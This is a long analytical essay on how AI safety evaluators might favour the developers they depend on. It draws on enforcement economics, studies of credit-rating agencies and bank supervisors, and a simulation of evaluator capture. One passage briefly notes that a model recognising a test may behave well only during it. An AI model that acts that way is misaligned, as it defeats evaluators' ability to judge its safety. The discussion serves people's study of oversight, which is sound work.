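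A better test would be to give a second team the unredacted evidence behind a random sample of past reports and ask it to reach its own conclusions before reading the originals. If concern for credibility keeps evaluators honest, the original reports should sometimes be milder than the second team's and sometimes harsher. If evaluators are building a double reputation, the originals should usually be milder, especially where redactions hid the most from readers. Reports on companies the evaluator doesn't work with, such as METR's tests of released DeepSeek and Qwen models, should not show this pattern.

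The timing of leniency would also help distinguish the two explanations. An evaluator building a private reputation should be lenient in its first few assessments of a new developer, while the developer is still learning what to expect. An evaluator using up its public reputation should become lenient after a long run of reports that the public trusted, whether or not the developer is new. The second team would have to use reports written before anyone announced the test, because an evaluator that expected a check would have a good reason to be honest.

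## How and why do overseers treat some firms more strictly than others?

Overseers treat some firms more strictly than others partly because inspections are limited, and watching a few firms closely can achieve more than watching all of them moderately. Unequal strictness can therefore be good policy and does not by itself show capture. But it can also come from favouritism or, as in the earlier example with four identical developers, from an evaluator that limits its losses by being lenient to only some of them.

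### Looking harder where problems are likelier

The simplest reason for an overseer to treat some firms more strictly is that they pose more risk. Suppose an evaluator has 12 weeks of reviewers' time for two developers. It thinks there is a 40% chance that A's model has a serious problem and a 10% chance that B's does. If a model has a problem, each week of search has a 20% chance of finding it if earlier weeks missed it. If the evaluator spends six weeks on each developer, it expects to miss 0.131 problems. If it spends nine weeks on A and three on B, it expects to miss 0.105, the fewest possible when dividing the time into whole weeks. B gets a third as much time as A because its model is less likely to have a serious problem, not because the evaluator is lenient.

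However, an evaluator's belief that one developer is riskier can seem confirmed even when it is false. A nine-week search finds 87% of serious problems, and a three-week search finds 49%. If A and B were equally risky, A would still build up the worse record because it was searched for longer, and the evaluator would think it had been right to focus on A.

Besides risk, an overseer can sensibly consider how much a firm would gain by breaking the rules. Garvie and Keeler (1994) studied a pollution regulator with limited powers and resources, and found that in most circumstances it spends more of its resources on the firms with the most to gain, which are those for which cutting pollution is most expensive. The equivalent in AI might be a developer that is behind its rivals and would lose a lot by delaying a release for safety tests.

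When bank supervisors focus on the largest banks, the others can become riskier. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate how they weigh one bank against another. Supervision reduced banks' risk, and supervisors gave disproportionate weight to large banks, especially after the 2008 crisis. Average risk across all banks rose when supervisors moved hours to the large ones. This may still have been the right choice, since the failure of a very large bank does more damage.

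A firm's treatment can also depend on which other firms share its overseer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' time, even after accounting for size, complexity and risk. So a bank can get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere just because its neighbours are smaller. Banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results than matched banks that got less, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. A developer that is an evaluator's largest client might get a closer look than it would from an evaluator with bigger clients.

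### Harrington's two groups

An overseer may also have good reason to treat identical firms differently. The economist Winston Harrington showed this in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), where he tried to explain a puzzle in American pollution control. Regulators rarely punished the violations they knew about, and the fines were small, but firms seemed to comply most of the time. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites Connecticut as a typical case from Harrington's figures. In an average year the state knew of about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221 each.

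The compliance figures are less reliable than the figures on fines. Heyes warns that regulators usually count a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. He cites a 1979 General Accounting Office report, which estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

In Harrington's model, the overseer divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It moves a firm to the strict group after catching it in a violation. The firm can return only after an inspection finds it complying.

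Suppose complying costs a firm 1 per period, the largest possible fine is 4 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the overseer inspects each firm with 20% probability, the expected fine is 0.8, so no firm complies.

Now suppose the overseer inspects each firm in the lenient group with a probability of 10% and each firm in the strict group with a probability of 20%. It moves violators it catches in the lenient group to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, it fines violators 4 and returns every firm it finds complying to the lenient group.

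Let *L* and *S* be the total discounted costs that a firm expects from the lenient and strict groups, if it violates in the first and complies in the second:

*L* = 0.9 × (0.9*L* + 0.1*S*)

*S* = 1 + 0.9 × (0.2*L* + 0.8*S*)

In the lenient group, the firm pays nothing now and has a 10% chance of being moved to the strict group. In the strict group, it pays 1 to comply and has a 20% chance of being moved back. The solution is *L* ≈ 2.43 for the lenient group and *S* ≈ 5.14 for the strict group, so moving back saves the firm about 2.70.

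A firm in the strict group that complies avoids an expected fine of 0.8 and gains a 20% chance of release in the next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.70 ≈ 0.49. Complying is therefore worth 1.29 and costs 1, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, complying is worth only about 0.24, because all it does is remove a 10% chance of moving to the strict group, so firms there violate.

The groups stop changing size when as many firms enter the strict group as leave it. Each period, 10% of the lenient group moves in and 20% of the strict group moves out, so the lenient group must be twice as large. A third of all firms are then in the strict group and comply. On average, the overseer inspects ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 20% ≈ 13% of firms per period, a third fewer than under the uniform scheme, and gets a third of firms to comply instead of none. Economists call this effect *enforcement leverage*.

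An outsider could easily mistake this for capture. The overseer never collects a fine, lets off the violators it catches in the lenient group, and spends a disproportionate share of its inspections on firms that are obeying the rules.

The scheme can't achieve full compliance with fewer inspections than a uniform policy, because a firm that always complies has no reason to fear the strict group. Getting every firm in the example to comply would take a 25% inspection rate for all of them. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on a lenient group if a single violation could be catastrophic. In a reply to Harrington, Raymond (1999) adds that the result depends heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the overseer knows their costs, and may not hold without them.

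Inspection errors also weaken the scheme. If inspections miss 30% of violations in both groups, complying in the strict group is worth only 0.93, and firms stop doing it. AI evaluations can miss violations because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. False accusations make permanent penalties dangerous. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) discusses a version of the model with a third group for habitual offenders, from which no firm can return. If inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

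### Choosing firms at random

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001, published as a journal article in 2003) presents a cheaper way to run the two groups. The overseer moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient group. As in Harrington's scheme, a firm leaves the strict group only after passing an inspection.

With the numbers above, the overseer would move about 7% of the lenient group each period and inspect about 14% of the strict group. The expected fine is then only 0.56, and the chance of release provides the remaining 0.44 that makes complying worthwhile. All four schemes in this table keep a third of firms compliant:

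| Scheme | Inspection rate, lenient group | Inspection rate, strict group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
| The same third of firms always in the strict group | 0% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Harrington's scheme at its cheapest | 1.9% | 19.4% | 7.7% |
| Friesen's scheme | 0% | 14.1% | 4.7% |

The overseer could do better than in the worked example by picking a third of firms once and inspecting only them. But this comparison isn't quite fair, because the worked example leaves a margin of 0.29 between the benefit of complying and its cost. In the other three schemes the two are exactly equal, so a small error in the overseer's estimates would end compliance.

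Random selection requires fewer inspections because the overseer doesn't have to catch a firm violating before moving it into the strict group. But if the overseer wants most firms to comply, it may not be able to move them there fast enough. In this example, Friesen's scheme can keep at most about 83% of firms compliant.

Firms in Friesen's strict group have done nothing different from the others, so an observer might suspect that the overseer holds a grudge against them. The overseer could rebut this suspicion only by showing that it had chosen the firms at random.

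### Deals and rankings

An overseer can also be strict with a firm on one matter and lenient with it on another. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offer this as another explanation for Harrington's puzzle. A regulator often deals with a firm on several matters, such as air and water pollution. Suppose there are two matters, complying costs 15 on each, and the largest fine for each violation is 10. If the regulator punishes both violations, the firm pays 20 in fines and complies on neither. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance on the other matter, the firm accepts because complying costs it only 15.

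The same offer can reduce compliance when fines are already high. A firm with costs of 8 on each matter would have complied on both without the deal, which lets it drop one. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40 and the fine is 10, offering every firm the deal raises compliance from 25% to 37.5%. If the fine is 30, the deal lowers compliance from 75% to 50%.

An evaluator might make a similar bargain by dropping its request to interview engineers in return for complete incident logs. This could be sensible for an evaluator with little power. An evaluator can bargain over what it examines, provided it tells readers what it didn't examine. But agreeing to leave a serious finding out of its report would mislead readers about the model's safety, whatever the evaluator got in return.

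*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) instead examines a scheme in which scrutiny depends on how a firm compares with others at the same time. The overseer compares firms by what they disclose, or by imperfect signs of their effort, and audits those that compare badly. Firms then compete to look more compliant than each other.

For example, suppose an evaluator can do one deep review a year and has two developers. If it tosses a coin, neither developer can change its 50% chance of a review. If it chooses the developer that looks worse, extra safety work might reduce a developer's chance to 30%. If a review costs the developer 10, this work saves it 2 on average, without any extra reviewing by the evaluator. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, combine this idea with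 Harrington's by making firms compete to avoid being targets for future audits.

Rankings have weaknesses in a field with few developers. If two developers cut their safety work by the same amount, each faces the same chance of review as before, so each benefits if neither tries too hard. If the ranking relies on disclosures, a developer that reports its problems candidly may look worse than one that hides them. A small difference between two developers can also produce a large difference in treatment, which an outsider could mistake for favouritism.

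### Does escalating scrutiny work?

The best evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which threatens repeat offenders with high fines and designates them "high priority violators". In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled a regulator and a plant that decides when to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated the burden that investment, fines and the designation placed on plants, using data from 2007–2013, according to a catalogue record of the article. They calculated that if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more strictly, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage the same.

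These effects are very large, but they come from a simulation. The agency didn't stop escalating, so the results depend on whether the model describes plants' decisions correctly.

Direct evidence also suggests that regulators behave roughly as Harrington proposed. Cason and Gangadharan describe a study by Helland of American pulp and paper mills, in which regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

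Cason and Gangadharan tested the theory on 114 students at Purdue University, who each made 61 decisions about whether to comply. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In the most revealing case, complying cost 200, which was more than the strict group's expected fine of 150. The theory predicts that everyone in the strict group will violate if a compliant person has only a 10% chance of release to the lenient group after an inspection, and that nobody will if the chance is 90%. In the experiment, 49% of decisions were violations in the first case and 37% in the second, so a higher chance of release reduced violations, but by much less than the theory predicts.

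The experiment suggests that an overseer should leave a comfortable margin, as the worked example does, rather than use the cheapest scheme that works in theory. However, students deciding alone for small sums may not behave like companies.

### An evaluator without fines

An AI evaluator has few staff and cannot impose fines, so it has to rely on how thoroughly it investigates. It can test a model for longer, interview more people or ask for more records.

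If the fine in Harrington's example is zero and nothing else changes, the scheme fails, because a developer in the strict group can violate without penalty. The evaluator has to make being in the strict group unpleasant in some other way. A deep review could do this, since it takes up engineers' time and may delay a release. The federal agency's designation is an encouraging comparison, because Blundell and colleagues estimate that the designation itself burdens most plants.

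Suppose a developer in the strict group bears a burden of this kind in every period, whether or not it complies. Complying then benefits the developer only through the chance of release, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 times the saving from release. For this to be at least 1, the cost of complying, the saving has to be at least 5.56. That requires the review to impose a burden of about 1.06 per period, slightly more than complying does.

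The developer can also leave, which a polluting factory usually can't. A firm in the strict group expected total costs of 5.14 in the original example with fines, but it expects about 10.6 when the burden replaces them. If ending the engagement would cost the developer 8, it would stay under the fines but leave under the burden. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) makes the related point that when firms can stay out of a regulated activity and regulators also reward good records, the largest possible penalty may not be the best one.

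An evaluator may do better to reward developers, for example with a quicker review after a good record. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* (2015) proposes a version of Harrington's scheme in which scrutiny also depends on whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology. An evaluator could similarly promise a shorter review to developers that install better monitoring of their AI agents, as long as it tests whether the monitoring works.

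Published findings can partly substitute for a fine. If a bad report does 4 units of damage to a developer in the strict group, the original example applies. But if redactions halve that damage, complying is worth only 0.89, and the developer stops complying.

Milder penalties may do little to deter violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did little by comparison. These findings may not apply to AI developers, because a report that makes the news may embarrass a firm more than a regulator's non-monetary sanction does.

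*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) reports a small randomized experiment in Norway. Announcing more frequent audits had no effect on firms' compliance, but auditing a firm substantially raised its later compliance. On-site audits also found more violations than firms' self-audits. If developers respond in the same way, an evaluator should use its limited staff for a few real reviews rather than spread them thinly to make a general threat look credible.

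The main obstacle is that a developer has to agree to a deeper search. METR looks more closely at Anthropic than at OpenAI largely because Anthropic has let it. In Harrington's model, a firm faces more scrutiny because it broke a rule, but here a developer may face more because it was open, while a secretive one gets a lighter review. An evaluator can partly correct this by testing a secretive developer's released models more heavily and by publishing both the access it asked for and the access it got.

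### Telling targeting from favouritism

The clearest sign of honest targeting is a rule that the evaluator stated beforehand, because without one it can nearly always think of a reason afterwards for treating developers differently. For example, it could announce that any developer with a serious incident in the past year will get eight weeks of testing for its next model, and every other developer will get four. If a developer has such an incident and gets only four weeks, outsiders can see that the evaluator has broken its own rule.

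Forteza and Noboa describe a trade-off in enforcement generally, where rules give better incentives than discretion but less flexibility. An evaluator that could never depart from its rule might have to ignore a new kind of risk. It could keep some discretion but publish each exception and the reason for it. It could also choose some developers for deep review by a lottery that outsiders can check, which would help correct mistaken beliefs about which developers are risky.

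The rule can be harder to follow than to write. In Harrington's example, inspectors find no violations in the strict group, because every firm there complies, but they find one at every inspection in the lenient group. Reviewers who want to find problems would be tempted to inspect the lenient group instead. But if they did, firms in the strict group would have less reason to comply.

This also makes it hard to judge an evaluator by what it finds. If an evaluator targets only by risk, one more week of search should be about equally productive everywhere. In the first example, the ninth week at A and the third week at B each have about a 1.3% chance of finding a serious problem. If the evaluator favoured A and gave it three weeks and B nine, the last week at A would have a 5.1% chance and the last week at B 0.3%. A gap this large suggests favouritism or a bad mistake about risk, but it could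 also come from a sound policy of deterrence, because Harrington's scheme leaves more problems among the firms watched less.

Tracking whether firms move between the lenient and strict groups helps to distinguish Harrington's scheme from favouritism. Under Harrington's scheme, a firm loses its lenient treatment if the overseer catches it breaking the rules, and can earn it back by complying. A favoured firm stays in the lenient group whatever the evaluator finds. With only a few developers and a few reviews a year, it could take several years to see the difference.

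Another sign is whether the evaluator records what it finds. An honest evaluator may examine one developer less closely than another, but it should describe the same problem the same way for both. Harrington's overseer doesn't fine violators in the lenient group, but it has to record their violations in order to move them to the strict group. An evaluator that leaves a serious finding out of its records can't claim to be following such a scheme.

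Exceptions can also suggest favouritism when they follow a pattern. An evaluator might shorten one review because a reviewer fell ill and another because a release date moved. But if nearly all the shortened reviews are of the developer that supplies the most money or access, favouritism becomes the more likely explanation.

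## Which firms does a dependent evaluator favour?

A dependent evaluator has the most reason to favour the developer whose business it depends on most, unless that developer's rivals object. Credit rating agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them the most business. But a study of audit offices found no leniency toward large clients. Nobody has yet measured favouritism among AI evaluators.

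### When several firms bid for one overseer

Economists use the term *common agency* when several parties each try to influence the same decision-maker. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, treat this as a *menu auction*, in which each bidder states what it would pay for every action the auctioneer might take. The auctioneer then picks the action it likes best, taking all the offers into account. A developer's menu might promise its evaluator more access after a mild report than after a harsh one, and a little extra if the evaluator is hard on a competitor.

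How an evaluator treats one developer therefore depends on what all of them offer. A menu auction can end in many ways, but Bernheim and Whinston concentrate on the case in which each bidder's offers reflect what the actions are worth to it. For example, a developer that gains 10 more from a mild report than from a harsh one would offer 10 more for the mild report. The auctioneer then chooses the action that is best for itself and the bidders taken together. According to *An optimal auction perspective on lobbying*, a political official in this position picks the policy that maximises the combined utility of the official and the lobbies.

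This result, which Bernheim and Whinston call efficient, is efficient only for those who take part. The public makes no offers, so its interests affect the outcome only if the evaluator cares about them or fears exposure.

### When rivals cancel each other out

Suppose developers A and B share an evaluator, and each has a model with a serious problem. A mild report is worth 10 to the developer it covers. Of this, 8 comes from winning the rival's customers and 2 from savings that don't hurt the rival, such as avoiding a delay. The expected damage to the evaluator's reputation from each mild report is 4.

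A would offer up to 10 for a mild report on its own model, which would leave the evaluator with 6 after the damage. B would offer up to 8 to prevent that report, and can do so by offering 6. The same happens with the roles reversed when the evaluator reports on B. The evaluator therefore reports honestly on both developers and collects 12, while each developer gives up 6 and still receives a harsh report.

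Now suppose only 2 of the 10 come from the rival's customers and the other 8 from savings. B would offer at most 2 to prevent a mild report on A. A can outbid B with 6, which is enough to match B's 2 and cover the evaluator's 4. The evaluator is now lenient to both firms.

| | Mostly rivals | Mostly shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a mild report to the developer | 10 | 10 |
| Part taken from the rival | 8 | 2 |
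| Part that costs the rival nothing | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of a mild report to the evaluator | 4 | 4 |
| What each developer gives the evaluator | 6 | 6 |
| Result | Honest about both | Lenient to both |

Customers that one developer wins from the other add nothing to the developers' combined gain from leniency, so the evaluator is lenient only if the rest of that gain is worth more than its reputation. Each developer gives the evaluator 6 whether the evaluator is honest or lenient, so an outsider who knew only the amounts given could not tell which it was.

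Shared interests matter even more when the evaluator sets one standard for everybody, such as how many days a test lasts or what counts as a serious finding. A weak common standard doesn't help either developer win customers from the other, so each gets only the shared gain, which is 8 each in the second case. If weakening the standard would cost the evaluator 10, neither developer would cover that alone, but the two together would. The deal could still fall through, because each would prefer the other to pay.

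According to a US Justice Department complaint quoted in Efing and Hau's *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), a 2004 memorandum called for the rating agency S&P to consult the managers responsible for client relationships when it discussed its rating criteria. A change in criteria that pleases one client can also help the other clients, so they have little reason to object.

Pressure from rivals makes an evaluator stricter, but not always more accurate. If A's model is safe but A isn't a client of the evaluator, A has nothing to offer or withhold. B would gain 8 from a false warning about A, which more than outweighs a reputational loss of 4. The theory therefore predicts leniency toward clients with weak rivals, and possibly excessive harshness toward firms that aren't clients.

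### Rating agencies and their best clients

Efing and Hau tested whether rating agencies favoured important clients. They studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011 in which issuers, mostly in Europe, turned pools of loans into securities. An issuer divides such a deal into *tranches*, slices that bear losses in a fixed order, and the agencies grade each one. They combined each deal's grades into one number based on the extra yield that investors usually demanded for securities with those grades, so a lower number means better ratings.

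Efing and Hau then added up the securities from the same issuer that each agency had rated in the six months before and after the deal. They compared how different agencies treated the same issuer, rather than comparing large issuers with small ones, because large issuers might have better loans or a better reputation. For example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave both about the same amount. They also controlled for overdue loans, guarantees, cash reserves and other signs of risk.

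Credit rating agencies gave better ratings to the issuers they did more business with. Roughly four times as much business (an increase of one standard deviation) improved a deal's rating by 41%, or about 0.04 percentage points of yield, compared with an average of 0.10. The 41% treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The exact figure is closer to a third, which is still a large favour.

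The effect was strongest where favours were hardest to detect. Efing and Hau's estimates imply almost no effect for a deal with one tranche and more than twice the average effect for a deal with ten. During the boom of 2004–2006, when few securities were failing, the effect was about 2.7 times as strong as in the years outside both the boom and the crisis that followed. In a 2013 discussion paper with the same title, they also found it particularly strong for deals backed by the worst loans.

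A simpler comparison gives a similar result. On average, Moody's withheld its top grade from 33% of a deal, but from only 26% when the issuer was among the largest tenth of its clients. These clients' loans were no safer in the smaller sample with data on late payments, where 1.44% of them were seriously overdue, against 1.24% for all the deals Moody's rated.

Efing and Hau point out that they measured relative favours, so the ratings of less important clients could also have been too generous. It is also hard to tell whether the leniency or the business came first. An agency may have rewarded a good client, or an issuer may have taken its business to the agency it expected to be most lenient. The issuer gets leniency and the agency gets business in both cases, but the agency changes its rating to keep a client only in the first.

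He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, studied the prices of mortgage securities. According to Efing and Hau, the study found that investors demanded higher yields from issuers with a large market share, as we would expect if investors suspected that these issuers' ratings were too generous. If so, the higher yields offset part of the benefit these issuers got from generous ratings. But investors could also have distrusted large issuers for other reasons, and an issuer's market share doesn't show how much any particular agency depended on it. Efing and Hau therefore measured the business between each issuer and each agency.

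Rating agencies can also depend on the issuers they rate for income from other services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services. It describes a study by Baghai and Becker that used data from India, where regulators began requiring agencies in 2010 to disclose whether they had other business with the issuers they rated. It concludes from the study that this income is still a source of conflict. The nearest parallel among AI evaluators is Accenture's separate business with Anthropic.

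### Bank supervisors

Some American bank supervisors depend on fees from the banks they supervise. Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, study how funding affects a bank regulator's incentives. If a bank switches supervisors, the old supervisor loses its fees. Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, write that banks could choose their regulators before the financial crisis, and that this led to a race to the bottom.

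Two supervisors are usually hard to compare, because the one that seems stricter may just oversee worse banks. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* describes a study that avoids this problem. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals, so the researchers could compare how both rated the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors.

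This is strong evidence that the supervisor's own position affects its judgment, but weaker evidence about the effect of fees, because state and federal supervisors differ in other ways. For example, a state supervisor may care more about local jobs and lending.

A bank can also get milder treatment through personal connections. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that nearly a third of US banks had a director who used to be a bank regulator or had advised one. These banks faced weaker discipline and shifted more of their risk to the public safety net. Lim and colleagues think this happened because the connections biased regulators, not because of an exchange of favours or the directors' knowledge of how to evade regulators.

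Eisenbach and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve doesn't always supervise large banks leniently. Needing a firm's business should make an overseer more lenient, whereas the risk that the firm's failure would be a disaster should make it stricter.

### Why auditors may have behaved differently

There are several possible reasons why rating agencies favoured their best clients while the audit offices that Reynolds and Francis studied apparently did not.

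Legal liability is the most obvious reason for an auditor not to favour its largest clients. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor that approved the accounts. Suppose one client is ten times as large as another but pays only four times the fee. If its accounts are false, investors may lose ten times as much, so the auditor risks ten times the damages for four times the income. Rating agencies had less to fear from lawsuits, because they could often defend a rating in American courts as an opinion protected by free speech.

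How overseers are paid could also matter. Efing and Hau quote the US Securities and Exchange Commission as saying that a rating agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating, although it sometimes got a smaller fee otherwise. An issuer that disliked a rating could therefore deny the agency most of its fee for work it had already done. An auditor normally gets its fee whatever it concludes. Dropping an auditor is also more conspicuous, because a listed American company must disclose the change.

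The two studies also differ in what they could detect. Several agencies often rate the same deal, so Efing and Hau could compare how different agencies treated the same issuer. A company normally has only one auditor at a time, so researchers have to compare different companies, and they can be less sure that they have accounted for every difference between large and small ones. Auditors may have been a little lenient to their best clients without Reynolds and Francis detecting it.

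The Sarbanes–Oxley Act can't explain their result, because Congress passed it two years after they published.

AI evaluators probably face less legal risk than auditors, since few people could show that relying on an evaluation lost them money. Evaluators can also improve on the rating agencies' fee arrangements by refusing fees that depend on the outcome, as Apollo does. But if an evaluator needs a developer's permission to publish, the developer can still block publication of a result it dislikes.

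### A simulated evaluator with something to sell

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if an evaluator made money from the developers it ranks. Its artificial market has six developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funders, a regulator, the press and an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores. The simulation runs for 40 rounds of about a month each.

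In the capture version of the simulation, a developer can pay to submit several versions of its model in a round, and the evaluator publishes the best score. This raises scores even if the model doesn't improve. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected score of a single version. Developers that pay also get early information about how new benchmarks weigh different skills. Two developers have large allowances for submissions, two have small ones and two have none.

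Something similar has happened in practice. Singh and others, cited by Dave and colleagues, documented that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4.

Dave and colleagues ran one version of the simulation in which developers, funders and the regulator followed fixed rules, and another in which language models made their decisions. The main outcome was market concentration, measured by the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many small firms.

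In the rule-based version, with 30 runs, capture raised concentration by 0.041. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a fifth of the time (p ≈ 0.20). The language-model version had only two matched pairs of runs. Each pair had one run with capture and one without, both started from the same random starting point, or *seed*. Concentration was lower with capture in both pairs, by an average of 0.029.

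In the language-model runs, a developer called Apex gained about 8 percentage points of market share. It had one of the small allowances and put slightly less of its budget into safety than it did without capture. Dave and colleagues suggest that capture helped whichever developer was best placed to use the extra submissions and early information, regardless of how safe its models were. The gap between published scores and what customers got also widened a little in both pairs.

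Two pairs are weak evidence, because both would move in the same direction half of the time even if capture had no effect on an outcome. Dave and colleagues say that the opposite results on concentration are only suggestive and that neither effect is established. They also chose some settings to make the effects easier to see, such as removing the usual delay in reporting scores.

The simulated evaluator also never decides to be lenient to anyone. It sells the same advantages to every developer on the same terms, so the simulation is better evidence about weak common standards than about favouritism. The simulation leaves out the evaluator's reputation and competition between evaluators, which are the main reasons an evaluator might stay honest.

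### The developer that is hardest to replace

A rating agency's clients differ mostly in how much they pay, and fees from one issuer can replace fees from another. AI developers also provide access to their models, which an evaluator often can't get from anyone else. An evaluator has more reason to please a developer when it would lose more by that developer leaving, after counting what it could get elsewhere.

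Suppose developer A pays a fee of 10, and the evaluator could fill the same time with another client who pays 9. Losing A would leave the evaluator 1 worse off. Developer B pays nothing but provides internal records worth 6 to the evaluator, and the best substitute for them is worth 1. Losing B would leave the evaluator 5 worse off, so it has more reason to be lenient to B even though only A pays.

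The developer with the most capable models will often be the hardest for an evaluator to replace, especially if the evaluator studies extreme risks. Leniency towards that developer could also do the most harm. On this reasoning, Anthropic may have more influence over METR than any other developer, because it gives METR the deepest access. But influence doesn't necessarily lead to leniency, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk report since METR staff began working inside the company.

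The findings of Lim and colleagues suggest another possible cause of favouritism. METR's six employees at Anthropic work alongside the company's staff and could come to trust them too much, even if METR could easily get similar access elsewhere. Closer contact also makes problems easier to notice, so the overall effect could be to make METR more or less lenient.

Rivals could counteract favouritism only if they knew about it. Bidders in a menu auction know what the others stand to gain, but developers can't normally read each other's contracts or unredacted reports. A developer can still test a rival's released models and publicise anything the evaluator missed, which raises the evaluator's risk of exposure.

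The developers also share some interests. If an evaluator reports that one company has lost control of its AI agents, legislators may respond with rules for every developer, so even a rival might prefer a milder report. Developers may also want the same contract terms. If Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over reports, as Reuters' sources claimed and the companies partly disputed, neither would have an obvious reason to object if the other obtained it.

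No study has measured whether AI evaluators favour the developers that are hardest to replace, or any other developers. Efing and Hau's method would suit the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic each work with several evaluators. But they had 1,404 pairs of deals and agencies, while the eight evaluators listed earlier have 21 known relationships with developers in total and mostly study different risks. A more practical test for now would be to have two evaluators, one that depends heavily on the developer and one that doesn't, assess the same claim about the same model. Both would need identical access, or the more dependent evaluator might look stricter just because it had seen more.

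## What changes when the same reviewers assess several developers?

When an evaluator sends the same people to several developers, its reports become more alike in both their standards and their mistakes. The teams may be very small; according to METR, a single staff member carried out its three-week test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. One person's habits can therefore matter as much as an organisation's incentives, and studies of vehicle inspectors and accountants suggest that individuals carry some leniency from client to client.

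### What a reviewer takes to the next developer

A reviewer who has worked with only one developer may not know whether a result is unusual. Suppose developer A's monitoring system misses 30 of 100 planted attempts at misbehaviour. That might look tolerable to her, but a reviewer who knows that B's system misses 5 will want to know why A's does so much worse, even if confidentiality stops her from mentioning B. Comparison can also make a reviewer lenient towards all the developers without her noticing. If B's system instead misses 35 and C's misses 40, A's looks good, although all three may be unsafe.

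She will also tend to hold them all to the same standard. Two reviewers might call the same fault "serious" at A and "moderate" at B just because they use the words differently. A strict habit learned with one client can also help others. Liu and Tong found in *The Effect of Public Firm Audit Regulation on Private Firm Auditing* that rules for auditing public companies can also benefit private ones, through audit partners, the senior accountants in charge of audits. A lax habit could presumably spread the same way.

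A reviewer who assesses several developers may later work for any of them. If she could work for only one developer, a harsh report might ruin her chances of a job in the industry. If she is equally likely to work for any of four, a harsh report on one puts only a quarter of her prospects at risk, and another may take it as a sign of skill. This protection disappears if all four prefer to hire people who were easy to deal with.

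Leniency can also help a reviewer keep her current job. Pierce and Snyder studied several thousand licensed vehicle inspectors and found that those who cheated, and those who worked for cheating firms, stayed in their jobs longer. Cheating may not have been the cause, since inspectors who stay longer also have more time to learn to cheat.

Finally, a shared reviewer has the same blind spots at every developer. Suppose four developers' models have the same fault, and 20% of reviewers would overlook it. If each developer has a different reviewer, the chance that nobody catches the fault is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one reviewer assesses all four models, the chance is 20%, because a reviewer who overlooks the fault once will overlook it every time.

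Sharing a reviewer doesn't change the expected number of misses, which is 0.8 either way. It raises the chance of finding the fault at all four developers from 41% to 80%. But if one discovery would be enough to warn everybody, separate reviewers are much safer, because at least one of them finds the fault 99.8% of the time.

### One error at Irregular, four developers

The break-ins during Irregular's security tests, described earlier, show how one supplier's error can affect several clients at once. The same issue affected tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

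This was a configuration error, not leniency. It may have come from shared software, shared staff or both, and the effect on the clients would have been the same.

If the four developers had used four suppliers, some suppliers might still have made mistakes, but probably not the same one. Four clients relying on the same supplier don't amount to four independent checks of its work, though a developer might have felt reassured that its competitors used Irregular too. On the other hand, once Irregular understood the problem, it could correct it for every client.

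### Vehicle inspectors who changed garages

Researchers can find out whether leniency belongs to a person or a workplace by following people who change workplaces. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) does this with inspectors who test car exhausts at private garages in a northern American state. An inspector can pass a polluting car by making temporary adjustments to it or by secretly testing a cleaner car in its place. Garages have a reason to allow this because drivers tend to return to a garage that passed their car, according to earlier research in California.

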